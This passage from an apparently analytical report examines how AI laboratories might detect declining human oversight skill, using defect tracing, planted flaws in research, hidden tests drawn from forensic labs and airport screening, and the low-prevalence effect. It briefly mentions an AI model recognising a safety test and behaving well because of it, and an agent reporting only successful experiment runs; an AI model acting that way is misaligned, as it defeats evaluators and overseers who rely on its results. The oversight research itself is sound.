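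That success rate depends partly on the people whose skill is in question. A separate copy of Claude marks a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. An engineer who no longer notices mistakes makes fewer corrections, so a loss of skill could raise the score. Better models probably explain most of the rise, since Claude also improved quickly on tests with no human reviewer. But a modest loss of skill could still go unnoticed.

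OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose real outcome it could establish. This makes the success rate depend less on what the researcher noticed, but it leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably take the most skill to judge. OpenAI also reports how often people intervened, which Bodkin and colleagues consider the closest either company comes to measuring understanding. But the record looks the same whether a researcher intervened because they had read the code and seen the problem, or because the program crashed and they wanted the agent to try again.

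OpenAI has also seen fewer questions in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and several teams report lower attendance at their troubleshooting sessions. It attributes this to agents solving the problems. If so, its researchers may be getting less practice at diagnosing failures, although a count of questions can't show whether they have become worse at it.

Approval rates are even less informative. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's figures by the software company Unless, reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act. That rate might be sensible, since most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, blocking every dangerous request instead of none lowers a user's approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

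The same summary describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers and reports that people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89 percent. These rates can't be calculated from approval records without knowing which commands were dangerous. The low rate for people probably has more to do with clicking through frequent requests than with an inability to recognise danger. Approving a command is also a different task from judging research.

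In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three kinds of measurement for tracking AI development inside the laboratories: how much of the research AI does, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in their actions, and where computing power goes. Bodkin and colleagues found that none of the measures from Anthropic or OpenAI covers whether staff understand the work. Neither company has said what result on any measure would make it slow down.

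Both companies have promised outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic wants them to monitor its key measures, among other duties. The evaluators would be well placed to find out how much flawed work gets past reviewers, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither promise includes testing people's understanding.

### Tracing defects back to the review

A defect found after approval is direct evidence that a reviewer missed something. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-produced work, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record any defects, their severity, and whether they were found during the review, after it but before the work went into use, or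 later. The results would include, for each level of severity, the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find.

With these records, a company can estimate a hit rate by dividing the flaws caught in review by all the flaws found so far. If the true hit rate is H and a share F of the missed flaws has since come to light, the estimate is

estimated hit rate = H / (H + (1 − H) × F)

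It equals the true rate only once every missed flaw has turned up.

| Share of missed flaws found so far | Estimate if the true hit rate is 80% | Estimate if the true hit rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One third | 92% | 67% |
| Half | 89% | 57% |
| All | 80% | 40% |

Recent reviews look better than old ones because their missed flaws have had less time to surface. A fair comparison uses the same waiting period for both, for instance by counting only flaws found within six months of each review. The first sign of a decline then arrives at least six months late, and flawed work is in use in the meantime. A longer wait would catch more flaws but delay the warning further. Chan and colleagues point out that errors in scientific papers may come to light only long after publication.

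Some errors are never discovered. A bug that crashes a program gets noticed, but a wrong conclusion about whether a safety method works may cause no visible failure, and people may build on it for years without repeating the experiment. Review records therefore underrepresent subtle errors, which a reviewer with fading skill would presumably miss first.

A decline in skill across a whole organisation can leave the estimated hit rate unchanged. Suppose the reviewers' true hit rate falls from 80 to 60 percent, while the people who test and use the work later go from finding half of the missed flaws to finding 19 percent. The estimate stays at 89 percent. The estimate can also fall when reviewers haven't lost any skill. If a company introduces a better automated bug-finder, it can turn up more old mistakes and make the original reviewers look worse. Running the same bug-finder over samples of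 old and new work would make the comparison fairer, but it would still miss any kind of flaw that the tool can't recognise.

Anthropic looked back in this way at the bugs behind past website incidents and estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught a third of them. All of those bugs had already got past the company's engineers, so the result can't show whether Claude is the better reviewer overall. It also doesn't include the number of bugs the engineers did catch, which is needed to estimate their hit rate.

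Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies to collect. People have to agree on what counts as a defect, which is harder for a research paper than for code, and much of the work mixes human and AI writing. The details of a review can still help explain why the reviewer missed a flaw. If they approved a change after two minutes, the likely problem is haste. If they spent an hour on it with the faulty lines open, lost skill is more plausible, unless an AI checker had already told them the change was fine.

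## Planting known flaws in research

To plant a flaw, an examiner takes research that other people have verified, changes it so that its conclusion no longer holds, and gives it to a reviewer along with sound work. The examiner then knows the right answer for every item, which review records alone don't provide, and can use the reviewer's verdicts to calculate a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and, from those two, a sensitivity (d′).

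In the 1990s, medical journals tested their reviewers by planting flaws in papers. More recently, researchers have planted flaws in hundreds of papers to test AI systems that review research. Hardly anyone has tested people who review AI research this way, so most of the evidence about human reviewers comes from the medical journals, while the methods for making flaws come mainly from the tests of AI systems.

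### Choosing the work and the flaw

Suppose a report concludes that a laboratory's new filter lets fewer dangerous requests through to its chatbot than the old one did. Before planting a flaw in the report, the examiner has to establish that this conclusion is right, for instance by having a second team repeat the analysis from the raw data. Otherwise, a reviewer who finds a mistake that was already there will seem to have raised a false alarm.

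*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 flaws in machine-learning papers to test AI systems. It used papers accepted by a leading conference, since these should contain fewer mistakes of their own. Published papers are less suitable for testing people, who can look them up. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) used altered versions of published papers to test reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Some reviewers came across the originals and either assumed that the work must be good or realised that someone had corrupted it and searched harder. A laboratory can avoid this by using unpublished research that the reviewer hasn't seen.

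The examiner then chooses a kind of flaw. Here are four that could go into the report on the filter.

| Kind of flaw | What is wrong in the report | Why the conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test data in the training set | Some requests appear both in the training data and in the test | The filter may have memorised the answers |
| Wrong statistical test | The analysis treats 5,000 answers from five training runs as 5,000 independent results | Answers from the same run tend to be right or wrong together, so the result looks more certain than it is |
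| Sign error | A formula subtracts a correction that it should add | The new filter's failure rate comes out too low |
| Missing control | The new filter had twice as much training data, and nobody trained the old design on the same data | The extra data may explain the improvement |

*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests giving journal reviewers test manuscripts with planted flaws, such as missing control experiments or improper statistical tests.

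### Setting the difficulty

A flaw that everyone finds is useless for tracking skill. Suppose a reviewer's false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent while their d′ drops by 0.5 on every kind of flaw. On blatant flaws, where d′ might start at 4, the hit rate would fall from 99.7 to 98.7 percent, too small a change to notice. On harder flaws, the same loss would lower the hit rate from 80 to about 63 percent.

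In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted subtle, clear and blatant flaws in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. A subtle numerical flaw was a second decimal place that differed between the abstract and the body, a clear one was a swapped digit, and a blatant one was percentages that added up to more than 100. The AI systems they tested generally found more flaws when the flaws were more obvious. These levels are comparable only within one kind of flaw, so a subtle misquotation may be much easier to find than a subtle mistake in the mathematics.

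The difficulty of planted flaws is hard to guess in advance. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 flaws in ten psychology papers, and the first version was too easy for AI systems. Litvak made it harder partly by deleting information from the papers, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure.

Xi and colleagues used an AI model to plant flaws that are hard to find. The model read each paper, listed its main claims, and rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. A second copy of the model removed flaws that looked too easy to find. A third copy then searched the altered paper, and the researchers discarded every flaw it found. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 flaws, and only 632 remained after both checks.

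This procedure selects flaws that are hard for a particular AI model to find, and people may struggle with different ones. An examiner who wants to test people should try the items on a few people first. The procedure is still useful in a laboratory where an AI checker reads everything before a person does, because only the human reviewer can catch the flaws that the checker misses.

The alteration also has to be a real flaw. When people checked a sample of the flaws in *FLAWS*, they judged 97 percent of the ones GPT 5 wrote to be valid, and 90 percent of the ones Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The rest only restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had. If one planted flaw in ten isn't a flaw, a perfect reviewer will score 90 percent. Litvak did not check all 100 by hand, and admits some unease about it.

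The altered report, code and figures must agree with each other, or the reviewer may notice the mismatch without understanding the flaw. Making harmless edits to the sound items as well helps ensure that signs of editing don't reveal which items are flawed.

### Mixing in sound work and marking the answers

Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper. One was clean, and the other three each had four flaws, one of each kind they were studying (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems). An AI system can review all four copies without remembering the previous one. A person who read more than one copy would spot the differences, so the examiner has to give the clean and altered copies to different reviewers.

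The flawed and sound items should also be alike in how exciting their results are. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a clinical trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment made no difference, and rated the methods higher in the version where it worked. An AI company that tested its reviewers on disappointing results one year and on breakthroughs the next could mistake this bias for a loss of skill.

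Markers check first whether the reviewer flagged the item, then whether they found the right place and named the right problem. Xi and colleagues scored location by asking each AI system for up to ten passages, ranked by importance, and giving credit if any matched a passage affected by the planted flaw. Counting more guesses raised the score with no change in the system's skill. GPT 5, the best of the five systems, found 19.2 percent of the flaws when only its top three passages counted and 39.1 percent when all ten did.

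People can raise their scores by writing longer lists of objections. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers and caught 66 of the 100 planted flaws, while the weakest system made 125 comments and caught 30. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the difference could reflect skill, a lower threshold for commenting, or both.

When a reviewer objects to an item labeled sound, the examiner should still check the objection, because the people who verified the item may have missed something. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted objections to their clean copies into confirmed problems, false alarms and ambiguous cases. If the reviewer is right, the examiner should correct the answer key and count the item as flawed for everyone who reviewed it.

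In the *BMJ* experiment, two researchers independently counted the planted flaws each review mentioned, without knowing who had written it. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pairs of editors who rated the general quality of the same reviews reached only 0.65. This consistency is an advantage over editors' ratings like those at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In a test of decline, the people counting flaws should also not know which year a review comes from, since someone who expects skill to fall may mark later reviews more harshly.

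### Journal reviewers found about a third of the flaws

William Baxt, Callaham and colleagues ran one of the first of these experiments at Callaham's journal, *Annals*, and reported it in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). They made up a clinical trial of a migraine drug, planted 10 major and 13 minor flaws in the manuscript, and sent it to all 262 of the journal's reviewers. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major flaws, and 68 percent of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

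In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues published an experiment at the *BMJ*. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers, some of whom did not know about the study. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no significant difference.

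The largest experiment used three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted flaws. About 600 *BMJ* reviewers took part, and they found an average of 2.58 major flaws in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). They found only about one of the five minor flaws (Houghton, 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*).

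| | Major flaws planted | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, *Annals* | 10 | about 33% |
| Godlee and colleagues, *BMJ* | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, *BMJ*, first paper | 9 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, *BMJ*, second paper | 9 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, *BMJ*, third paper | 9 | 33% |

These shares probably understate what the reviewers could see. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in the *BMJ*'s eight-flaw experiment and described it in a 2015 letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had listed three fatal flaws, said the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted, but they never asked. Counting flaws would give her three out of eight, although she had reached the right verdict and knew why.

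But stopping early can't explain all of the misses, because reviewers who saw nothing fatal had no reason to stop. In the *Annals* experiment, reviewers who recommended acceptance found only 17 percent of the major flaws, while those who recommended rejection found 39 percent. The *BMJ* papers showed the same pattern. The flaw reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others. An examiner can mostly avoid early stopping by planting one serious flaw per item and using more items.

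The *BMJ* figure of a third is not a reliable forecast for AI laboratories, because the *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid volunteers who worked from a manuscript, often on a topic outside their own field. A reviewer in a laboratory can usually open the code and rerun the analysis.

The experiments picked up differences between reviewers. According to Houghton, the standard deviation of the number of major flaws found on the first *BMJ* paper was 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and thorough, luck would have produced no more than about 1.4.

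### Training, and papers of unequal difficulty

Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers. After the first paper, they gave one group a day of teaching, another a package to study at home, and a control group neither. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major flaws, and the control group found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

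Other trials at medical journals have been similarly discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled the trials and found that training did not improve the quality of reviews. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. An employer who finds that reviewers have lost skill therefore shouldn't count on a one-day course to restore it.

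One effect of the *BMJ* training did last. On the third paper, 91 percent of the reviewers who had studied at home recommended rejection, compared with 74 percent of the control group. The training may only have made them more willing to reject papers. None of the three journal experiments included a sound manuscript, so they cannot distinguish a change in reviewers' skill from a change in their willingness to reject.

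The control group's scores also suggest that differences in difficulty between tests can look like changes in skill. Without training, this group found about 2.6 major flaws in the first paper, 2.1 in the second and 2.7 in the third, most likely because the flaws in the second paper were harder to find. An employer using these papers as annual tests would have seen scores drop by nearly a fifth, as large a drop as in the Polish colonoscopy study, and then recover completely. To correct for this, testers can give half the reviewers one set of items first and the other half the other set, then swap. Differences in difficulty then cancel out when the two groups' scores are averaged.

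Reviewers who drop out can also distort the trend. Those who left the *BMJ* experiment after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major flaws in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. A laboratory should compare the same people's scores from one test to the next, because the average score will rise if the weaker reviewers stop taking part.

### Omissions, and the lack of human scores

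In Litvak's test, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted flaws, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. To create one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without those statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask whether they had.

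Omissions are plausibly hard for people too, since nothing on the page is wrong, but Litvak tested no human reviewers. He cites an earlier test in which AI models did badly at identifying which parts of a document were missing, even when given the original. A patient person could do that, so some of the difficulty may be specific to AI models. Omissions matter a great deal in AI research, where an agent might run an experiment ten times and report only the successes. An examiner should score them separately to find out whether human reviewers miss them too.

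The other two tests have no human scores either. In *FLAWS*, people judged whether the planted flaws were valid and whether the AI systems had found them, but did not have to find any themselves. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of AI models to mark the reviews, and had a person check the marking on one paper. Their best systems found 71 percent of the flaws in astrophysics and 81 percent in machine learning. Comparing these figures with the journal reviewers' 30 percent can't show whether AI reviews better than people, because the papers and flaws were different.

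In the astrophysics results, the only system that always fetched the cited papers found 47 percent of the planted misquotations, while no other system found more than 27 percent. Human reviewers' findings also depend on what they can look at. If a laboratory gives its reviewers the raw data one year and only the written report the next, their scores will fall even if their skill has not declined.

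In Eric Gan's 2026 benchmark, AI-assisted human reviewers of machine-learning code scored an AUROC of 0.68 and ranked the real flaw first in 38 percent of flawed cases. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen flawed item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the suspicion scores for flawed and sound items follow bell curves of equal width, 0.68 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7. Because these reviewers had AI help, their scores can't serve as a baseline for unaided skill.

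### Estimating how many real flaws remain

Planted flaws can also roughly indicate how many real ones the reviewers have missed. Software testers have estimated how many bugs are left in a program this way since the 1970s, and call the method error seeding.

Suppose an examiner adds 20 planted flaws to a large batch of research. The reviewers find 12 of them, or 60 percent, along with 30 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the 30 are 60 percent of the total. The batch then contained 50 real flaws, and 20 remain. In general,

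real flaws remaining = (real flaws found / hit rate on real flaws) − real flaws found

The examiner has to infer how often reviewers catch real flaws from how often they catch planted ones, and this is the method's weak point. If real flaws are half as easy to find as planted ones, the answer changes a great deal.

| | Hit rate on real flaws | Real flaws in total | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws as easy to find as planted ones | 60% | 50 | 20 |
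| Real flaws half as easy to find | 30% | 100 | 70 |

Planting only 20 flaws also leaves the estimate uncertain because of chance. If reviewers find 60 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for their hit rate is about 39 to 78 percent. Even if real and planted flaws are equally easy to find, anywhere from 8 to 48 real flaws could remain. Planting 200 would narrow that range to between 15 and 27, but it would not correct for any difference in difficulty between planted and real flaws.

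Planted flaws show changes in reviewers' skill more reliably than its absolute level. If reviewers consistently catch real flaws half as often as planted ones, a drop in the hit rate from 60 to 48 percent on planted flaws means a drop from 30 to 24 percent on real ones, a fall of one fifth in both cases. The laboratory doesn't need to know the ratio between the two rates, as long as it stays the same. But a new AI model may well change the ratio by making fewer simple mistakes, so that most of the remaining flaws are obscure.

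Making a separate estimate for each kind of flaw also helps. If the examiner plants ten cases of leaked test data and ten missing controls, the reviewers may be much better at finding the leaks.

| | Planted flaws found | Real flaws found | Estimated real flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test data | 9 of 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Missing control | 2 of 10 | 8 | 32 |
| Both kinds together | 11 of 20 | 17 | 14 |

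Estimating the two kinds of flaws separately gives a total of 33 remaining flaws, more than twice the 14 from a combined estimate. The combined estimate does not account for most of the real flaws being the kind that reviewers tend to miss.

Litvak suggests a similar correction for estimating how common each kind of error is in real papers. If AI systems catch 10 percent of one kind of error, the true number is about ten times what they report. Litvak also explains that the correction won't work yet, because when no system can catch a certain kind of error, there are no reports to multiply.

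### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to this method is that an examiner can only plant flaws that someone has foreseen. In 2016, hardly any examiner would have thought to plant a safety result that was wrong because the AI model had recognised the test and behaved well because of it. The next important kind of mistake may be just as unfamiliar, and a reviewer who is excellent at finding leaked test data may miss it. Gan and Gan accept this limit in their framework, which defines a person's checking ability only for a specified error.

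Greenhalgh took the objection further in her letter. She thought reviewing was a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the *BMJ*'s staff wrongly saw it as a technical job of spotting errors. In her view, artificial studies of reviewing tend to confirm what their designers already believed, because they carry the designers' assumptions.

Xi and colleagues partly answer the objection by having an AI model generate flaws from the claims in each paper instead of from a fixed list. The model can therefore produce a flaw that makes sense only in that paper and that no checklist would include. But the flaws are still limited to those the model can generate and create by rewriting text.

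Examiners can plant real mistakes from past research instead of relying on their imagination. Xi and colleagues describe a collection of 91 errors in 83 papers, compiled by Son and colleagues, in which people worked out what had gone wrong. Such collections take a lot of work to make, because authors who withdraw a paper often give vague reasons, and the paper may contain other mistakes besides the one they mention. A laboratory can draw on its own past research more easily, since it can ask the people involved and rerun the code. Its collection would still contain only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed.

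A test with planted flaws can detect a decline without covering every kind of flaw. A reviewer who used to find leaked test data and missing controls but no longer does has lost a skill that matters, even if they can still spot unfamiliar problems. A steady score is much weaker evidence that reviewers have kept their skill. They may remember a few familiar checks, perhaps because they keep practising them on the test, while losing the broader understanding they would need to notice something new.

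To detect a loss of skill that familiar flaws don't reveal, the examiner can include a kind of flaw that has never appeared in the test before. People outside the review team should devise it, and the examiner should score it separately and replace it with another new kind next time. New kinds will vary in difficulty, so some researchers who still run their own experiments should take the same test for comparison. If the reviewers keep up with these researchers on familiar flaws but fall further behind them on new ones each year, the reviewers are losing skill even though their score on familiar flaws is steady.

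## Hidden tests, announced tests and real work

A reviewer who finds 80 percent of the planted flaws in a test may find a smaller share of the flaws in real work, because people may try harder when they know they are being tested and because tests usually contain far more flaws than normal work. An employer can address the difference in effort by hiding test items among the real work. No one appears to have published results from hidden tests of AI research reviewers, so the evidence comes from crime laboratories, airports and breast screening. People in those fields mostly examine images and objects, whereas a reviewer has to follow an argument.

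### Mock cases in a Houston crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center analyses evidence, mainly for the city's police. In 2015 its head, Peter Stout, began giving analysts tests disguised as ordinary cases, according to Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026). Forensic practitioners had often called such tests impractical or impossible, as Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) recount in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*.

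*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory tests its analysts with mock cases. A quality division, separate from the laboratory's sections and reporting to senior management, invents a case to which it knows the answer. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content, removes the supplier's label and fills in the police form with a made-up suspect. Staff then hand the package in at the police property room. If a case needs a request for analysis, the request carries the name of a real police officer who has agreed to this. The division tells the officer about the test so that they don't give it away if an analyst calls. In firearms, the section's own managers make the evidence. The laboratory aims for mock cases to equal about 5 percent of each section's monthly output.

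Analysts had completed 901 mock cases by the end of 2018. Forty of these were second opinions that the analysts knew were part of a check. They recognised 51 of the other 861, or 6 percent. The rate varied between sections. For example, analysts recognised 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons but 31 of 284 drug cases. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's reference collection. Another analyst noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would put their hands.

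An analyst who spots a mock case wins a coffee-shop gift card, and one who wrongly reports a real case as a test pays a dollar. This scheme shows the laboratory which disguises fail, but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Some analysts may not have reported weaker suspicions, so 6 percent is a minimum.

The laboratory judged all 901 results satisfactory. When a result surprised the quality division, the division had made a mistake preparing the mock case. In one, its staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The mock cases also exposed a weakness in procedure when a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work. But if everyone passes every time, the pass rate is of little use for detecting a gradual decline.

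The fingerprint cases left more room for failure. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 prints in 144 mock cases over about two and a half years. Examiners made no false positives, but they did make other kinds of error. When the fingerprint database included the person who left a print, 42 percent of searches listed that person as a candidate. That figure depends on the search software and the quality of the print as well as on the examiner, so a fall in it would not be enough to show lost skill.

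Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 mock cases completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The results below are for the comparisons that had a definite right answer.

| | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
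| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error. Sometimes the marks are too poor to settle the matter, and the managers included difficult items on purpose. But an examiner who is losing skill could still avoid recorded errors by answering "inconclusive" more often. A reviewer of AI research can similarly avoid a verdict by asking for one more experiment whenever they are unsure. A hidden test should therefore record how often a reviewer declines to decide, separately for flawed and sound work. It should also record each person's own verdict. The Houston figures are the agreed conclusions of two examiners, so one examiner's loss of skill could go unnoticed if the other is competent.

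### Tests that people know about

Accredited forensic laboratories also have to give their staff announced tests, which they usually buy from an outside supplier. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report that error rates on the leading supplier's firearms tests are generally 1 percent or less. The supplier's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. Tests this easy can identify an incompetent examiner, but a good one could get noticeably worse and still pass.

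Hundl and colleagues describe one of the few direct comparisons of hidden and announced tests, a 1977 national study that sent laboratories some samples as announced tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on the disguised samples. A change in the threshold for reporting a positive would have raised one kind of error and lowered the other. So if the two sets of samples were equally difficult, the laboratories must have been less accurate when they did not know they were being tested.

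Announced tests don't always make people look more skilled than they are, however. In a 2023 test from the same supplier, examiners compared four bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One came from a different type of firearm and was easy to rule out, but for the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19 percent of the time. An investigation by the examiners' professional association found that some had assumed a test must contain a match. One examiner had wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers, so picked the nearest definite answer.

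The results for bullets from different guns look like this next to Houston's hidden test:

| | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, hidden test (72 comparisons) | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| 2023 announced test, three harder bullets (840 answers) | 32% | 48% | 19% |

The bullets were different, and Houston's answers had to satisfy two examiners from a single laboratory, so the table can't show how much of the gap came from knowing about the test. The gap does fit the association's finding that people guess at what a test contains. A reviewer who opens an announced test of AI research will expect to find flaws. Guessing would be less useful if some batches had no flaws and reviewers were told that such batches exist.

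### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security officers rarely see a real bomb, so many airports show them fake ones. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a gun, knife or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. An officer who flags the threat learns immediately that it was fake. Officers whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take extra training, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Under European Union rules, these officers can return to screening only after passing a separate test of reading X-ray images.

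This is probably the closest existing model for monitoring reviewers continuously. But the score leaves out false alarms, so officers in danger of falling below the standard can raise their score by flagging more bags.

The false threats can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 images from its system. The officers judged that 24 percent had visible faults, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They thought 26 percent showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems affected 34 percent of the images. The share was 65 percent when the system had put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8 percent when it had put the threat in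 a bag.

Officers at this airport found 88 percent of the false threats during normal work, but it is unknown how many they found by noticing that the images were fake. The raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for and still judged only 14 percent of the images artificial overall, so officers working at normal speed probably miss many of the signs. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose. Over several years, though, an officer could learn to recognise the fakes while getting worse at finding real weapons, and their detection score would stay steady or even rise. Reviewers who receive planted flaws every month might likewise learn to recognise the examiner's habits.

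### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

Real weapons are much rarer than false ones, and rarity itself makes people miss things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in radiologists and airport officers too.

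Most of the effect comes from a higher threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched one set of images where about half contained a target and another where 1 to 30 percent did. People required much more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, a difference of 1.8 standard deviations on average. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Professionals shifted their thresholds about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower than 1.8.

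The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. If nearly every image is harmless, the feedback nearly always confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. Several experiments without feedback found little or no shift. In some sorting tasks the shift went the other way, and people counted more doubtful cases as belonging to a category as examples of it became rarer. Reviewers of AI research seldom find out whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them than in Wolfe's experiment, but no one seems to have measured it.

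If sensitivity stays the same, a rise in misses from 7 to 30 percent means that the threshold has gone up by 0.95 standard deviations. On a test where half the items are flawed, the same shift would take a reviewer with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms to about 46 percent hits and 1 percent false alarms, lowering accuracy from 85 to about 72 percent.

| | Share of items flawed | Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
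|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50% | 1.28 | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Ordinary work | 1% | 2.23 | 46% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

An employer who used the test score to predict ordinary work would expect the reviewer to miss one flaw in five, but the reviewer would miss more than half, even though their skill had not changed.

When the curves for flawed and sound items differ in width, d′ also moves with the threshold. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) analysed an experiment in which 31 airport officers examined some images normally and others after being told to flag more readily. Their d′ fell when they flagged more readily, although their skill had not changed. The index dₐ, which allows for curves of unequal width, stayed constant when its slope s was set to 0.6. A test with many flawed items can make reviewers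 flag more readily, and so overstate their hit rate in real work and understate d′. To compare results from year to year, a laboratory should keep the share of flawed items the same in every test.

### Planted flaws can change what people find

If people miss targets because they are rare, planting extra ones should help. It did in all four of Becker and colleagues' experiments, in which students searched for particular letters among similar ones. The researchers added probes, which were extra searches that always contained a target. In the third experiment, adding probes raised the share of real targets that students found from 68 to 76 percent. Detection improved even when students got no feedback on the probes.

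The improvement was limited to targets that appeared in the probes. In one experiment, students looked for two letters at once. When every probe contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter in the real trials but not the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in probes, which may explain the difference. Reviewers who often see leaked test data in planted items may similarly get better at finding that flaw but no better at noticing a missing control.

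False targets can also cause many false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) used them in a simulation of breast screening. In the standard procedure, two people examined each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, only one person examined each image at first, and used the time saved to examine "catch trials", extra images that always contained a false tumour. The catch trials raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

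In the more realistic of two experiments, people working with catch trials found more of the real targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20 percent. Their sensitivity was no better than under double reading, and Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic. Most participants were students with no training in mammography, but the result is still a warning to any laboratory that hopes to replace a second reviewer with planted flaws. If reviewers objected to a fifth of all sound research, people would spend a lot of time rechecking it.

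The two sets of experiments differ on false alarms, probably because their targets were not equally easy to recognise. Becker's letters were easy to recognise once seen, and students almost never raised a false alarm. Chen and Howe's false tumours resembled the background. Flaws in research are more like the tumours, since a reviewer can look directly at a faulty line and still be unsure whether it is wrong.

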